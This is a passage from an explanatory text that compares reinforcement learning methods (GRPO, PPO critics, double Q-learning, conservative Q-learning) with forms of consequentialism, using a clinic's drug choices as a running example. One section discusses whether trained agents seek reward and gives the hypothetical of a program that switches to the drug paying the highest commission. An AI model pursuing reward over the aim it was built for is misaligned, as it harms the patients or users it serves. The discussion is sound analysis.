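Averaging over more patients reduces the effect of luck. Drug A looks better than average when the average return of its patients exceeds 60. The chance of this is 50% after one patient, about 11% after 25, and below 2% after 100. A program that updates after every patient can get a similar effect by taking small steps, so that no single patient changes the policy much.

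### Replacing the critic with a group average

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) uses no critic. For each problem, a language model writes several answers, and the average reward of the group takes the place of the critic's estimate. GRPO then divides each answer's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

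Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so training penalizes a useful step in a failed solution as much as the mistake that ruined it. If all the answers earn the same reward, each advantage is 0.

Suppose Jill's program treats four new patients with the same symptoms. It prescribes A twice, with returns of 100 and 0; B once, with a return of 80; and C once, with a return of 0. The group's average return is 45, and the returns differ from it by +55, −45, +35 and −45. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation of about 46 gives +1.2, −1.0, +0.8 and −1.0, so the lucky prescription of A still gets the most credit.

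*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the division introduces statistical bias. In groups of two, this bias can lead Jill's program to the wrong drug. The higher of two unequal returns always gets +1 and the lower −1, however large the gap between them, so training only takes into account which drug did better. If 60% of patients are of type 1, drug A does better than drug B 60% of the time, and training pushes the program towards A, even though A's expected return is 60 and B's is 80. Training has replaced the expected return with a rule like doing whatever is most likely to be best, which is the rule that would make Jill gamble.

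Without the division, the average update favours B again. Large groups also reduce the problem, because their standard deviations are all similar, so the division mostly changes the step size. The reversal cannot occur when every answer is either right or wrong, as in much mathematical training, because an action's expected reward then equals its chance of success.

Whether a critic is worth having depends partly on how much luck is left in each update. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, break down the average squared error of an update based on $B$ episodes:

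$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_B - g\|^2 = \|b\|^2 + \frac{V}{B}$$

Here $g$ is the true gradient, $\hat g_B$ is the estimate, $b$ is its *bias*, or systematic error, and $V$ measures how much single episodes vary. Using more episodes shrinks the second term but not the first. A critic reduces the variation but adds bias when training bootstraps from the critic's mistaken estimates.

In more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally led when each update used few episodes, but GRPO often caught up with or overtook it when each update used many. On mathematical problems, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic at about 1,000 answers per update, and matched the two versions that relied on it less. With a simulated running robot and episodes of 200 actions, those two versions of PPO stayed ahead of GRPO even at 65,536 episodes per update. For the robot,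 the researchers focused on GRPO without the division, because dividing can give too much weight to uninformative groups.

Bias matters for the comparison with expectable consequentialism as well as for efficiency. If the critic is wrong and training bootstraps from it, even the average update partly reflects the critic's errors, and collecting data from more patients does not correct this.

### Right acts without deliberation

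A trained policy can prescribe drug B for every patient without comparing drugs. Doing so is right under expectable consequentialism but not under reasonable consequentialism, which requires the policy to reach a conclusion about the consequences before acting, and it reaches none.

A program trained with GRPO may never have estimated the value of any particular drug, even during training. GRPO calculates the average return of each group, uses it to adjust the program's weights, and then discards it. PPO has a critic that estimates the average return for the patient's symptoms, but not for each drug. Training may therefore differ from the past deliberation of an experienced doctor who now prescribes a treatment out of habit, because the doctor once concluded that the treatment was best.

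This is less damaging for expectable consequentialism because a criterion of rightness is different from a decision procedure. Expected return can be the criterion for all three designs even though each uses a different procedure. A procedure that involves no calculation can even be better by that criterion. A doctor with a dying patient may do better by following a protocol than by starting a long calculation. Similarly, a language model may do better by following its policy than by choosing steps with a critic that ranks them almost at random.

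Reasonable consequentialism is less flexible because an agent must follow part of the procedure to act rightly. Selecting a policy for its results during training does not by itself guarantee that the policy reaches any conclusion about consequences.

### Choosing a rule and choosing an act

Selecting a policy by its overall results resembles rule consequentialism, as Card and Smith's equation suggests. Card and Smith report that critics of that theory often object that rules fail to treat each situation as unique. Its defenders reply that people are bad at working out the best act in each situation, and that shared rules help them coordinate and give them better incentives.

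The objection has little force against a policy that observes the whole state and can respond differently in each state. The best such policy takes an action with the highest $Q^*$ in every state, so the best rule consists of the best acts.

Evaluating individual acts and evaluating rules can give different results when one rule has to cover several acts that it cannot distinguish. Suppose a program sees each patient at two visits, the symptoms are the same both times, and it keeps no record of what it did. Exactly one dose of a drug is worth 100, while no dose and two doses are each worth 0. Always giving the drug scores 0, and so does never giving it. The best rule is to give it with a probability of one half at each visit, which scores 50. If the program follows that rule at one visit, giving and withholding the drug at the other each have an expected value of 50, so evaluating either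 act on its own gives no reason to randomize, even though the best rule requires it.

A rule can also govern many agents at once. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people who live along a river throw their garbage into it. One more household's garbage makes no difference to the river, so driving to the dump seems to bring only inconvenience. Yet everyone would be better off if everyone used the dump. Under rule consequentialism, each household should use the dump even if nobody else does.

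An agent that treats the other households as part of its environment will learn to use the river. If one policy controls every household and the reward counts everyone's benefit, the rule of using the dump has the higher expected return. But training may not find that rule, because the policy gradient evaluates single actions given the policy's current behavior, not the rule as a whole. If nearly every household uses the river, a rare trip to the dump still brings only inconvenience.

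Procrastinate's case shows that this need not trap the agent. Accepting is worth only 30 at first, so training makes it less likely. But when the agent accepts and then writes the review, it earns 70 more than expected, so training makes writing more likely. Accepting becomes the better choice if the probability of writing passes 60% before the agent stops accepting, but if the agent stops accepting first, it never learns to write.

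### Reward as a training signal and as a goal

Even a policy with the highest possible expected return may not be trying to obtain reward. Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment, argued in 2022 that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. In the policy gradient, reward is a multiplier that makes some actions more likely. If a designer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that led it to do so, such as recognizing rubbish and picking it up, and none of these has to represent the reward.

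One objection is that training selects agents that collect a lot of reward. Turner replied that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is always the only red one, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as collecting reward. Evolution similarly selected people for reproductive success, but people do not generally aim for it.

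*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the optimization that happens in training from the optimization an agent does when it acts. If training stops before the agent is used, only the second continues. If the agent keeps learning during use, both happen at once. Maximizing expected return describes the first process, and that description alone doesn't establish what a trained agent aims at, or whether it aims at anything.

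Turner's argument does not rule out agents that pursue reward. A language model learns about reward from its training text, so reinforcement learning can strengthen any thoughts about reward that it already has. Turner did not account for this in 2022 and now considers reward-seeking more likely. The argument also fits policies trained without search better than it fits AlphaZero, which compares moves by predicting the result that its reward measures.

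Expectable consequentialism requires only right acts, so an agent that aims at something other than reward may be no worse. Jill's program could act rightly by aiming at patients' recovery or by following a fixed habit. But what the program aims at matters when circumstances change. If the clinic replaced the reward with commissions without retraining the program, a program that aimed at recovery would keep prescribing B, while one that aimed at reward might switch to the drug with the highest commission.

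### Planning inside a trained policy

A policy trained without a model of its environment might still learn to look ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated this in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They define an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

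Bush and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to predict where the agent would later go and which way it would push each box. The probes predicted this much better from the agent's internal activity than from the board alone. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plans they decoded became more accurate. In some puzzles, the agent appeared to form a simple route, find that it would not work and replace it.

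Researchers tested whether the plans affected behaviour by altering the agent's internal activity to represent a longer route than it would normally take. When they altered the final layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of tests and pushed a box along a long route in 80.6%. Random changes of a similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of tests. This is strong evidence that the plans guide the agent's actions. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because much of it consists of selected examples.

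Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Some parts of its memory, called path channels, store which way a box will move from each square. The network's weights extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, so that another path can replace it. Erasing the information in 37 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels. The researchers found similar structures in four more networks that they trained independently.

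Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban player and the research question from Bush and colleagues' paper, but not its findings. On average, the team recovered 8.33 of the 11 findings that Du and Chung had listed from the paper. It missed the finding that the player plans from both ends, and was less successful with interventions than with probes. The study provides only limited independent confirmation, because Chung worked on both studies and the original paper may have been in the AI models' training data.

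Evidence from other settings is mostly behavioural. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that agents trained without a model in a simulated foraging world return to places they have visited and explore when uncertain. Researchers usually associate these behaviours with agents that have a model. Learned habits could also produce these behaviours, so they are weaker evidence of planning than changing a plan inside the network and seeing the agent follow the changed plan. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

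The Sokoban results undermine the assumption that an agent trained without a model never considers consequences before it acts, but they do not show that it forms the kind of estimate reasonable consequentialism requires. Sokoban involves no chance and the player sees the whole board, so for a player that reasons perfectly, the expectable consequences of a move are its actual consequences. Jill has to weigh two possible types of patient, and an agent could plan perfectly in Sokoban without being able to do that.

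## Errors in the estimates

An agent that weighs uncertain outcomes has to use estimates, which contain errors. How much harm these errors do depends on how the estimates are used. If the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick one that it has overrated. If training uses the estimates only as a point of comparison for complete returns, even large errors may only slow training down.

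### The highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose that Jill's clinic tests ten new drugs, each with a true value of 80. It gives every drug to a small group of patients and takes the group's average result as its estimate. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, so every estimate is unbiased. Jill then picks the drug with the highest estimate. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so her drug will appear to be worth about 95 when it is worth 80.

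The errors average out for a drug that Jill names in advance, but not for one she picks because its estimate is high. If $\hat Q_i$ is the estimate for drug $i$ and $Q_i$ is its true value, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat Q_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mathbb{E}[\hat Q_i] \;=\; \max_i Q_i$$

The highest estimate is never lower than the estimate for the best drug and is sometimes higher, so on average it is too high.

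This does no harm when all the options are equally good. But suppose Jill can also choose an older drug, which she knows is worth 85 because thousands of patients have taken it. About 97.5% of the time, at least one of the ten new drugs will appear better, so she will nearly always give up a drug worth 85 for one worth 80. The overestimate grows with the number of options. The highest estimate would be about 25 too high with a hundred equally good drugs, and almost 50 too high with a million, which is roughly the number of alternatives Feldman thought a real Dr. Jill would face.

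Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, named the effect in decision analysis, which ranks options by their calculated values. They show that anyone who takes these values at face value will be disappointed on average. In their illustration, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking option then appears to be worth 0.85 on average. The disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart. This pattern still held after Smith and Winkler corrected errors in their simulation in 2007.

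### How the bias spreads in Q-learning

Reinforcement learning researchers had met the problem earlier. Q-learning's target includes the highest estimate for the next state, so it takes a maximum at every update. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens when a network's estimates contain random errors. They assumed that each error is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. If $n$ actions are equally good, the maximum is too high by an average of

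$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

For ten drugs and errors with a standard deviation of 10, $\varepsilon$ is about 17.3 and the formula gives 14.2, close to the figure for normal errors. The bias disappears if one action is so much better that its range of error doesn't overlap with any other action's. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, than in games, where few are.

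Bootstrapping passes the bias back to earlier steps. If a treatment had three stages, each with ten equally good options and fresh errors of the same size, the highest estimate would be too high by about 15 at the last stage, 31 at the middle stage and 46 at the first.

Discounting makes this more dangerous. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The correct values rise as it gets closer, but on a long path they differ so little from one step to the next that a small overestimate can reverse their order. In Thrun and Schwartz's worst-case analysis, Q-learning should fail on a path of 60 steps with five actions unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0094, less than 1% of the reward.

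Thrun and Schwartz also tested a simulated robot that had to get around an obstacle. Even with the most successful method of estimation, the robot failed to learn at all when the discount factor was 0.98 or higher. With one of the weaker methods, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1. Among other remedies, they suggest relying more on actual rewards and less on other estimates.

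### Double Q-learning

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposed using one set of data to pick an action and another to estimate its value. Jill could do this by giving every drug to two groups of patients. She would pick the drug with the best result in group A and use its result in group B as the estimate. Group B's errors wouldn't affect her choice, so they would average out, and with ten equally good drugs her estimate would average 80.

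The algorithm applies this idea to Q-learning by keeping two tables of values, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$:

1. In state $s$, choose an action $a$ using both tables, for example by averaging them and exploring at random some of the time. Observe the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. Pick one of the tables at random to update.
3. If it is $Q_A$, find the action that $Q_A$ ranks highest in the next state, $a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')$, but take its value from $Q_B$:

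$$Q_A(s,a) \leftarrow Q_A(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q_B(s',a^*) - Q_A(s,a)\,]$$

4. If it is $Q_B$, do the same with the tables swapped.
5. Continue from $s'$.

Van Hasselt proves that both tables converge to the optimal values under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning, including that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

With limited data, the method can underestimate instead. Suppose there are only two drugs, worth 80 and 70, and the errors in each group have a standard deviation of 10. Group A will rank the worse drug first about 24% of the time, so the estimate from group B will average $0.76 \times 80 + 0.24 \times 70 = 77.6$. The higher of the two estimates within a single group would average 82. The average of 77.6 is below the best drug's value of 80, but it equals the average value of the drug Jill picks.

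A second group therefore corrects the estimate of a drug's value but doesn't guarantee a good choice. If Jill compares group B's result for her pick with the older drug's value of 85, she will still switch to the new drug about 31% of the time, which is much better than 97.5%. Researchers often take the same precaution with trained models. For example, Kazemnejad and colleagues chose the best version of each model on one set of problems and reported its accuracy on another.

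### Why a posterior mean avoids the bias

Jill can also avoid the bias without splitting her data, by asking what each drug is worth given everything she has observed. Let $D$ stand for all the data, and let $m_i = \mathbb{E}[Q_i \mid D]$ be the posterior mean for drug $i$, its average value according to the posterior. Suppose she picks drug $i^*$ by any rule that uses only $D$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Q_{i^*} \mid D\,] = m_{i^*} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\,m_{i^*} - Q_{i^*}\,] = 0$$

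The data fully determine her choice, so the choice gives her no further information about the drug. The posterior mean is already adjusted for the fact that a very high result is probably partly luck.

For a worked case, suppose Jill has reason to believe that new drugs like these are worth 80 on average, with a standard deviation of $\tau$ from one drug to another. With normally distributed values and errors, the posterior mean is

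$$m_i = 80 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 10^2}\,(\hat Q_i - 80)$$

If all the drugs are equally good, $\tau$ is 0 and every posterior mean is 80, regardless of the trial results. If $\tau$ is 10, each posterior mean is halfway between 80 and the drug's estimate. The highest of the ten estimates would then average about 102, and that drug's posterior mean and true value would both average about 91.

This adjustment can also change the ranking when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose $\tau$ is 10, one drug has an estimate of 95 with an error of 10, and another has an estimate of 90 from a larger trial with an error of 5. Their posterior means are 87.5 and 88, so Jill should prefer the second drug.

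The guarantee holds only if the starting assumptions are sound. If Jill assumes that $\tau$ is 10 when the drugs are all equal, the posterior mean for the best-looking one will average about 88, which is still too high. The data can help her, because if the ten estimates differ by about as much as their errors would explain, that is a sign that the drugs hardly differ. *Hierarchical* Bayesian models use this information by estimating both each option's value and how much the options vary. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used such a model.

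Expectable value is an average over what the evidence supports, so it corresponds to the posterior mean. The figure of 95 is not the expectable value of Jill's drug, even though she calculated it correctly from unbiased data.

### How accurate critics are in language-model training

PPO doesn't take a maximum over estimated values, so this bias is less of a concern for language models trained with it. But their critics seem to be much better at predicting which problems are hard than which steps help.

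Kazemnejad and colleagues' critic picked the best of five next steps hardly more often than chance, yet its *explained variance* was between 0.7 and 0.9, which by the usual standard indicates a well-trained critic. Explained variance is the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for. It is 0 for a critic that always gives the average and 1 for a perfect critic. By the end of training, about 65% of the critic's values were within 0.05 of the success rate found by sampling. Its errors grew as a solution went on. The researchers suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, while later steps are too varied for that.

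Wang and colleagues tested whether a critic can predict whether a solution is getting better or worse. At five stages of training, a model with eight billion parameters wrote eight answers to each of 64 problems. The researchers stopped each answer at nine points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and sampled 128 continuations from each point to estimate the chance of success. They then checked whether the critic predicted the direction of change between neighbouring points. An ordinary critic was right 50.3% of the time at the first stage and 45.9% at the last, no better than chance. In one solution, a false claim reduced the chance of success by 0.99, but the critic's value rose by 0.04.

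The paper's own critic, which adds up changes in the log-odds of success, was no better than the ordinary one at the first stage, but over the other four it was right 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points more often. Some of the measured changes may be sampling noise, which would pull any critic's score towards 50%. But leaving out changes smaller than one standard error increased the gain only slightly, to between 4.9 and 7.4 points.

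Wang and colleagues report a larger gain, of 15 to 20 points, in how often the *sign* of the advantage was correct. This measure is easier to improve because their critic's values always lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting such a value from the reward gives a positive number when the reward is 1 and a negative number when it is 0. A critic that always answered 0.5 would do equally well on the same answers.

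*Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares a critic with the group average, which gives every step of every solution to a problem the same value. The researchers kept a small language model fixed, trained a critic on its answers, and tested the critic at about 5,000 points in solutions to roughly 1,000 mathematical problems. They estimated the correct values by sampling 20 continuations from each point. The average error was 0.164 for the group average. For the critic, it was 0.161 to 0.169 on solutions it had not seen in training and 0.152 to 0.158 on those it had. The critic's values were also nearly the same as the group average, so the researchers describe it as collapsing to that baseline.

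Some of this error comes from the measurement, because with only 20 continuations even a perfect critic could appear to be wrong by up to about 0.09 on average. But grouping solutions by the numbers that had appeared in them so far reduced the error to 0.136 on these problems, and sampling only two continuations from each point gave a similar result in a later test.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable figures in *T1*. They trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal. The reward was the number of automatic tests the model's work passed, divided by 20. After they trained the critic for one pass through a separate set of tasks, its explained variance settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In an earlier run without this warm-up, the explained variance started at −33.6 and was below zero for about half of the recorded steps. The earlier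 run also used a different reward and different tasks, so the warm-up may not account for the whole improvement.

### What the measurements have in common

These results are compatible because a critic can predict outcomes well across problems without any information about individual steps. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each hard problem and a 90% chance of solving each easy one, with equal numbers of each. During a solution, the chance of success is either 5 points above or 5 points below that figure. A critic that has learned only which problems are hard will always output 0.1 or 0.9. Its estimates account for more than 98% of the variance in the true chances, but they are useless for comparing two steps in the same solution.

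Explained variance is even less informative when researchers measure it against actual outcomes, as Yang and colleagues did. In this example, the critic would score 0.64 against outcomes of 0 and 1, while even a perfect critic would score 0.65, because the remaining variance is due to chance.

| Study | What the critic has to do | Result | Score without knowledge of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | Find the best of five next steps | Near chance for most of training | 20% |
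| Wang and colleagues | Predict whether the value rises or falls within a solution | 50.3%, falling to 45.9% | About 50% |
| Chen and colleagues | Estimate the value at a point in a solution | Average error of 0.152 to 0.169 | 0.164 |
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | Account for differences in true values | 0.7 to 0.9 | Can be high |
| Yang and colleagues | Account for differences in actual returns across tasks | 0.71 to 0.86 | Can be high |

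High scores are especially easy for a critic to get on the terminal tasks, because the number of tests varies between tasks. Half of the tasks had no more than about four tests and the largest had about 35, so a critic could predict much of the return just by recognizing tasks with many tests. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, kept only problems that the model solved between 10% and 80% of the time, which removed many of the easy distinctions between problems.

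### When a wrong critic adds only noise

A critic that is nearly useless for comparing steps does not necessarily teach the policy the wrong thing. If training uses complete returns, the estimated advantage is

$$\hat A_t = G_t - \hat V(s_t)$$

The subtracted value averages out whether or not it is correct, as in the derivation of the policy gradient. Kazemnejad, Wang and Yang and their colleagues all used critics with complete returns in their main experiments.

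For example, with Jill's original three drugs, the policy starts out equally likely to prescribe each one, and its average return is 60. Suppose the critic wrongly gives a value of 90. Prescribing B returns 80, which is 10 below the critic's value, so every prescription of B makes B less likely. But A and C return 50 on average, which is 40 below it, so prescribing them makes B more likely by a larger amount. The average change in B's score, before multiplying by the step size, is $+6.7$ whether the critic's value is 60 or 90.

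Errors in the estimated value add noise to the update. With the correct value of 60, the change in B's score has a standard deviation of about 14. With a value of 90 it is about 17, and with a value of 200 it is about 63, so the program would need about 19 times as many patients for an equally reliable update. The critic that started without a warm-up had an explained variance of −33.6, which means that subtracting its values made the variance of the returns almost 35 times as large.

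In practice the separation isn't quite complete, because PPO limits how far each update can move the policy and many implementations rescale the advantages. But it helps explain how models can improve while their critics rank steps almost at random, and it explains why more accurate value estimates are still useful. When Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with nine sampled continuations from each step, the smaller of their two models matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth as many updates, and the larger in just over a third as many.

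A more accurate critic doesn't always help. In preliminary runs with a smaller model, Yang and colleagues raised the critic's learning rate. The critic's explained variance then became positive at step 30 instead of step 50, but the rewards stayed flat. They concluded that the tasks and tests were giving the model too little to learn from, which no critic could fix.

### When it changes what the policy learns

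With bootstrapping, the critic also supplies part of the result:

$$\hat A_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

The last term still averages out, but the next state depends on the action, so errors in $\hat V(s_{t+1})$ can favour one action over another. Suppose the full effect of Jill's drugs appears only after a year, but the program updates its policy after a week, using the critic's value for the patient's condition then. Drug A makes most patients look healthier in the first week, so the critic values their condition at 90, although their eventual return averages 50. It correctly values the condition of patients who took B at 80. On average, the updates then treat A as 10 better than B when it is 30 worse, until the critic's estimates improve.

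Many programs mix the two methods. A setting called $\lambda$ determines how much weight later information receives, with complete returns at $\lambda = 1$ and the one-step formula at $\lambda = 0$. The choice matters a great deal for long texts because, at $\lambda = 0.95$, a final result that arrives 100 tokens later has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Almost all of the estimated advantage then comes from changes in the critic's value over the next few dozen tokens, and Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary critic could not predict the direction of such changes.

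### Acting on a mistaken estimate

In the earlier example, ten new drugs are each worth 80 and an older one is worth 85. A program that takes its estimates at face value will prescribe the new drug that appears to be worth 95. This choice is right by the belief-relative standard, but it is wrong by the evidence-relative standard if the evidence supports a value of about 80 for each new drug. The program had all ten results and the size of each trial, which were enough to show that the highest estimate was probably too high.

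An error due to an unlucky sample is different. If the evidence indicates that new drugs vary widely, the best-looking one may have a posterior mean of 91. Prescribing it is then right by the evidence, even if it turns out to be worth only 80, because there was no way to tell from the evidence that this drug's results were inflated by chance. There was no way to tell in the first case either, but there was reason to expect some inflation in the results of whichever drug ranked highest.

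An action can also fail by both standards. Suppose a program has learned correct values of 50 for drug A and 80 for drug B, but it acts on a separate policy that still prescribes A because a few patients happened to do well on it early in training. Neither the program's evidence nor its estimates support that prescription. If the program has a policy but no estimates for the drugs, the evidence-relative standard still applies, but the belief-relative standard may not, because nothing in the program clearly counts as a belief about which drug is best.

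This is closer to the situation of a language model trained with PPO. The finished model does not act on the critic's values as beliefs, so a model trained on complete returns can learn to take the right steps even if its critic would have ranked them wrongly. The program that learned to prescribe A from one-week check-ups is not protected from its critic's errors in this way. If its records also contain one-year results, the evidence supports B, and prescribing A is wrong judged by that evidence, however confident the critic's estimate of 90 for those patients was.

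## Value estimates for things never tried

The errors in the clinic's drug trials came from small samples, so more patients would have reduced them. An action that nobody has taken has no sample. A table of values would have no estimate for that action, but a neural network returns one for any action it receives as input, even if there is no data on that action.

### A drug with no patients

Suppose Jill's clinic acquires drug D, which no doctor there has ever prescribed. D is so strong that most patients cannot tolerate it. It cures 40% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so it is worth 40. The clinic's program receives a description of each drug, and its records cover three weaker drugs from the same family, which were worth 35, 55 and 75 at strengths of 1, 2 and 3. D has a strength of 4, so the network continues the line and estimates D's value at 95. A program that picks the highest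 estimate will prescribe D instead of B, and its patients will lose 40 on average.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call this *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Data from more patients on drugs A, B and C would not reduce it. The estimate for D could also have been too low, but an estimate of 20 would have done no harm, because B would still have ranked first. As with the optimizer's curse, taking the maximum favours estimates that are too high. The problem is worse for robots, because no dataset can cover all their possible movements.

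### How the error spreads

When more steps follow, the estimate for D also affects the estimates for actions that do have data. Suppose Jill can refer patients to a specialist who stocks both B and D. The records contain thousands of referrals, and the specialist prescribed B every time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a referral is worth $0.99 \times 80 = 79.2$. But Q-learning's target uses the highest estimate at the next step, which is 95 for D, so it values a referral at $0.99 \times 95 \approx 94$. The program would then refer a patient who could have immediately had a treatment worth 85. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as an error that "bootstraps backward and contaminates other estimates".

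Errors at successive steps also add up. If every update adds the same overestimate $\delta$, the total error at one step is $\delta$ plus the discounted error from the next:

$$\varepsilon = \delta + \gamma\,\varepsilon \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, the total approaches 100 times $\delta$ as episodes get longer. An overestimate of 0.5 per step then approaches 50, which is more than the difference in value between B and D. Over ten steps, the total is about 9.6 times $\delta$.

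*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that without discounting or chance, the error in a value estimate is exactly the sum of the one-step errors that follow it. A critic can therefore have a small training error and still be badly wrong about the value at the start of a long task. If the one-step errors are independent and about 1 in size, they partly cancel, and their total after 100 steps is typically about 10. If they are all overestimates of 1, the total is 100. Taking a maximum at every step pushes the errors towards overestimation.

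### Learning with and without new data

An agent that learns online can correct its estimate by trying the drug. With a step size of 0.1 and every result equal to the average of 40, three patients would bring the estimate for D down from 95 to just over 80, and a fourth would bring it to 76. The program would then go back to B. Together, the four patients would have lost 160. The estimate for D would still be far too high, but it would no longer affect any prescription.

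In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent learns from a fixed set of records and takes no actions during training. This suits medicine, where experiments can be dangerous. But if the records contain no patients on D, no result will contradict the estimate of 95.

Researchers had studied this problem before deep learning, but Fujimoto and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration of how badly it affects deep networks. They used a simulated one-legged robot and a standard algorithm that should, in principle, be able to learn from anybody's data. They ran three experiments:

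- In the first, the learner received a million steps of varied experience, which another agent had collected while exploring heavily.
- In the second, two agents trained at the same time on identical data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced it.
- In the third, the learner received a million steps from an expert.

In every experiment, the learner did much worse than the agent that had collected the data. The second experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, yet the gap appeared in every trial. In the third, the learner soon stopped choosing the expert's actions and chose others whose value it overestimated, and its value estimates diverged.

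To address this, the researchers limited the learner to actions resembling those in the data. A second network proposes such actions, and the learner takes the one with the highest estimated value. This method matched or beat the agent that had collected the data in all three experiments. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) likewise found that existing algorithms did worse on Atari games than the policy that had produced their data, and that a version of the restricted method did best.

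### Conservative Q-learning

A designer can instead leave every action available and lower the estimates for unfamiliar ones. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the training objective. It lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises the values of actions in the data, while the usual error term keeps well-documented actions close to their recorded results. For a one-step problem with a table of values and a fixed policy, the result is

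$$Q(a) = \bar G(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right)$$

Here $\bar G(a)$ is the average return of action $a$ in the records, $\beta(a)$ is its share of the records, $\pi(a)$ is how often the policy takes it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.3 and the policy always prescribes the same drug. If that drug makes up 80% of the records, its value falls by less than 0.1. If it makes up 1%, its value falls by about 30. Drug D has no recorded results to offset the penalty, so its value keeps falling until the policy stops prescribing it.

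The penalty depends on how rare a drug is in the records, not on how much evidence they contain about it. The formula lowers the drug's value equally whether one patient in a hundred received it or 10,000 in a million did. Kumar and colleagues show that a smaller $\alpha$ is enough when there is more data, so a designer can lower it for larger datasets.

They prove that, under certain conditions, a large enough $\alpha$ makes the estimated value of the policy no higher than its true value, although single actions may still be overrated. They also compared estimated and true values for a simulated hopping robot. The alternative in this comparison trains several networks and uses the lowest of their estimates:

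| Source of the data | Conservative Q-learning | Lowest of 20 networks | Lowest of 2 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert policies | 43 too low | 24,000 too high | 3.7 million too high |
| Mixed policies | 11 too low | 2,500 too high | 15 million too high |
| Medium policy | 7 too low | 885,000 too high | 26 trillion too high |

The robot's performance improved too. An expert scores about 100 on the scale used. When the methods learned from an expert's data, a standard algorithm scored 0.7, while simple copying and conservative Q-learning both scored about 110. When the data mixed expert and random behaviour, copying scored 10 and conservative Q-learning again scored about 110.

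*SMAC* (2026) still describes errors in value estimates as the main obstacle for offline methods. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports that one-step bootstrapping struggled with long tasks at every setting tested, and suggests that accumulating errors may fundamentally limit how far offline learning can scale. One response is to follow the recorded actions for several steps before using an estimate. This reduces the number of estimates, but any bad decisions in the records then lower the apparent value of the actions before them. Xu and colleagues therefore follow the records only while their critic rates the recorded action at least as highly as several alternatives. Their method did better than earlier ones on long tasks, though it still relies on the critic to judge which actions are good. Another response is to shorten the task, but *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss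 in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning from segments of fixed length can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data.

### Optimizing against a learned score

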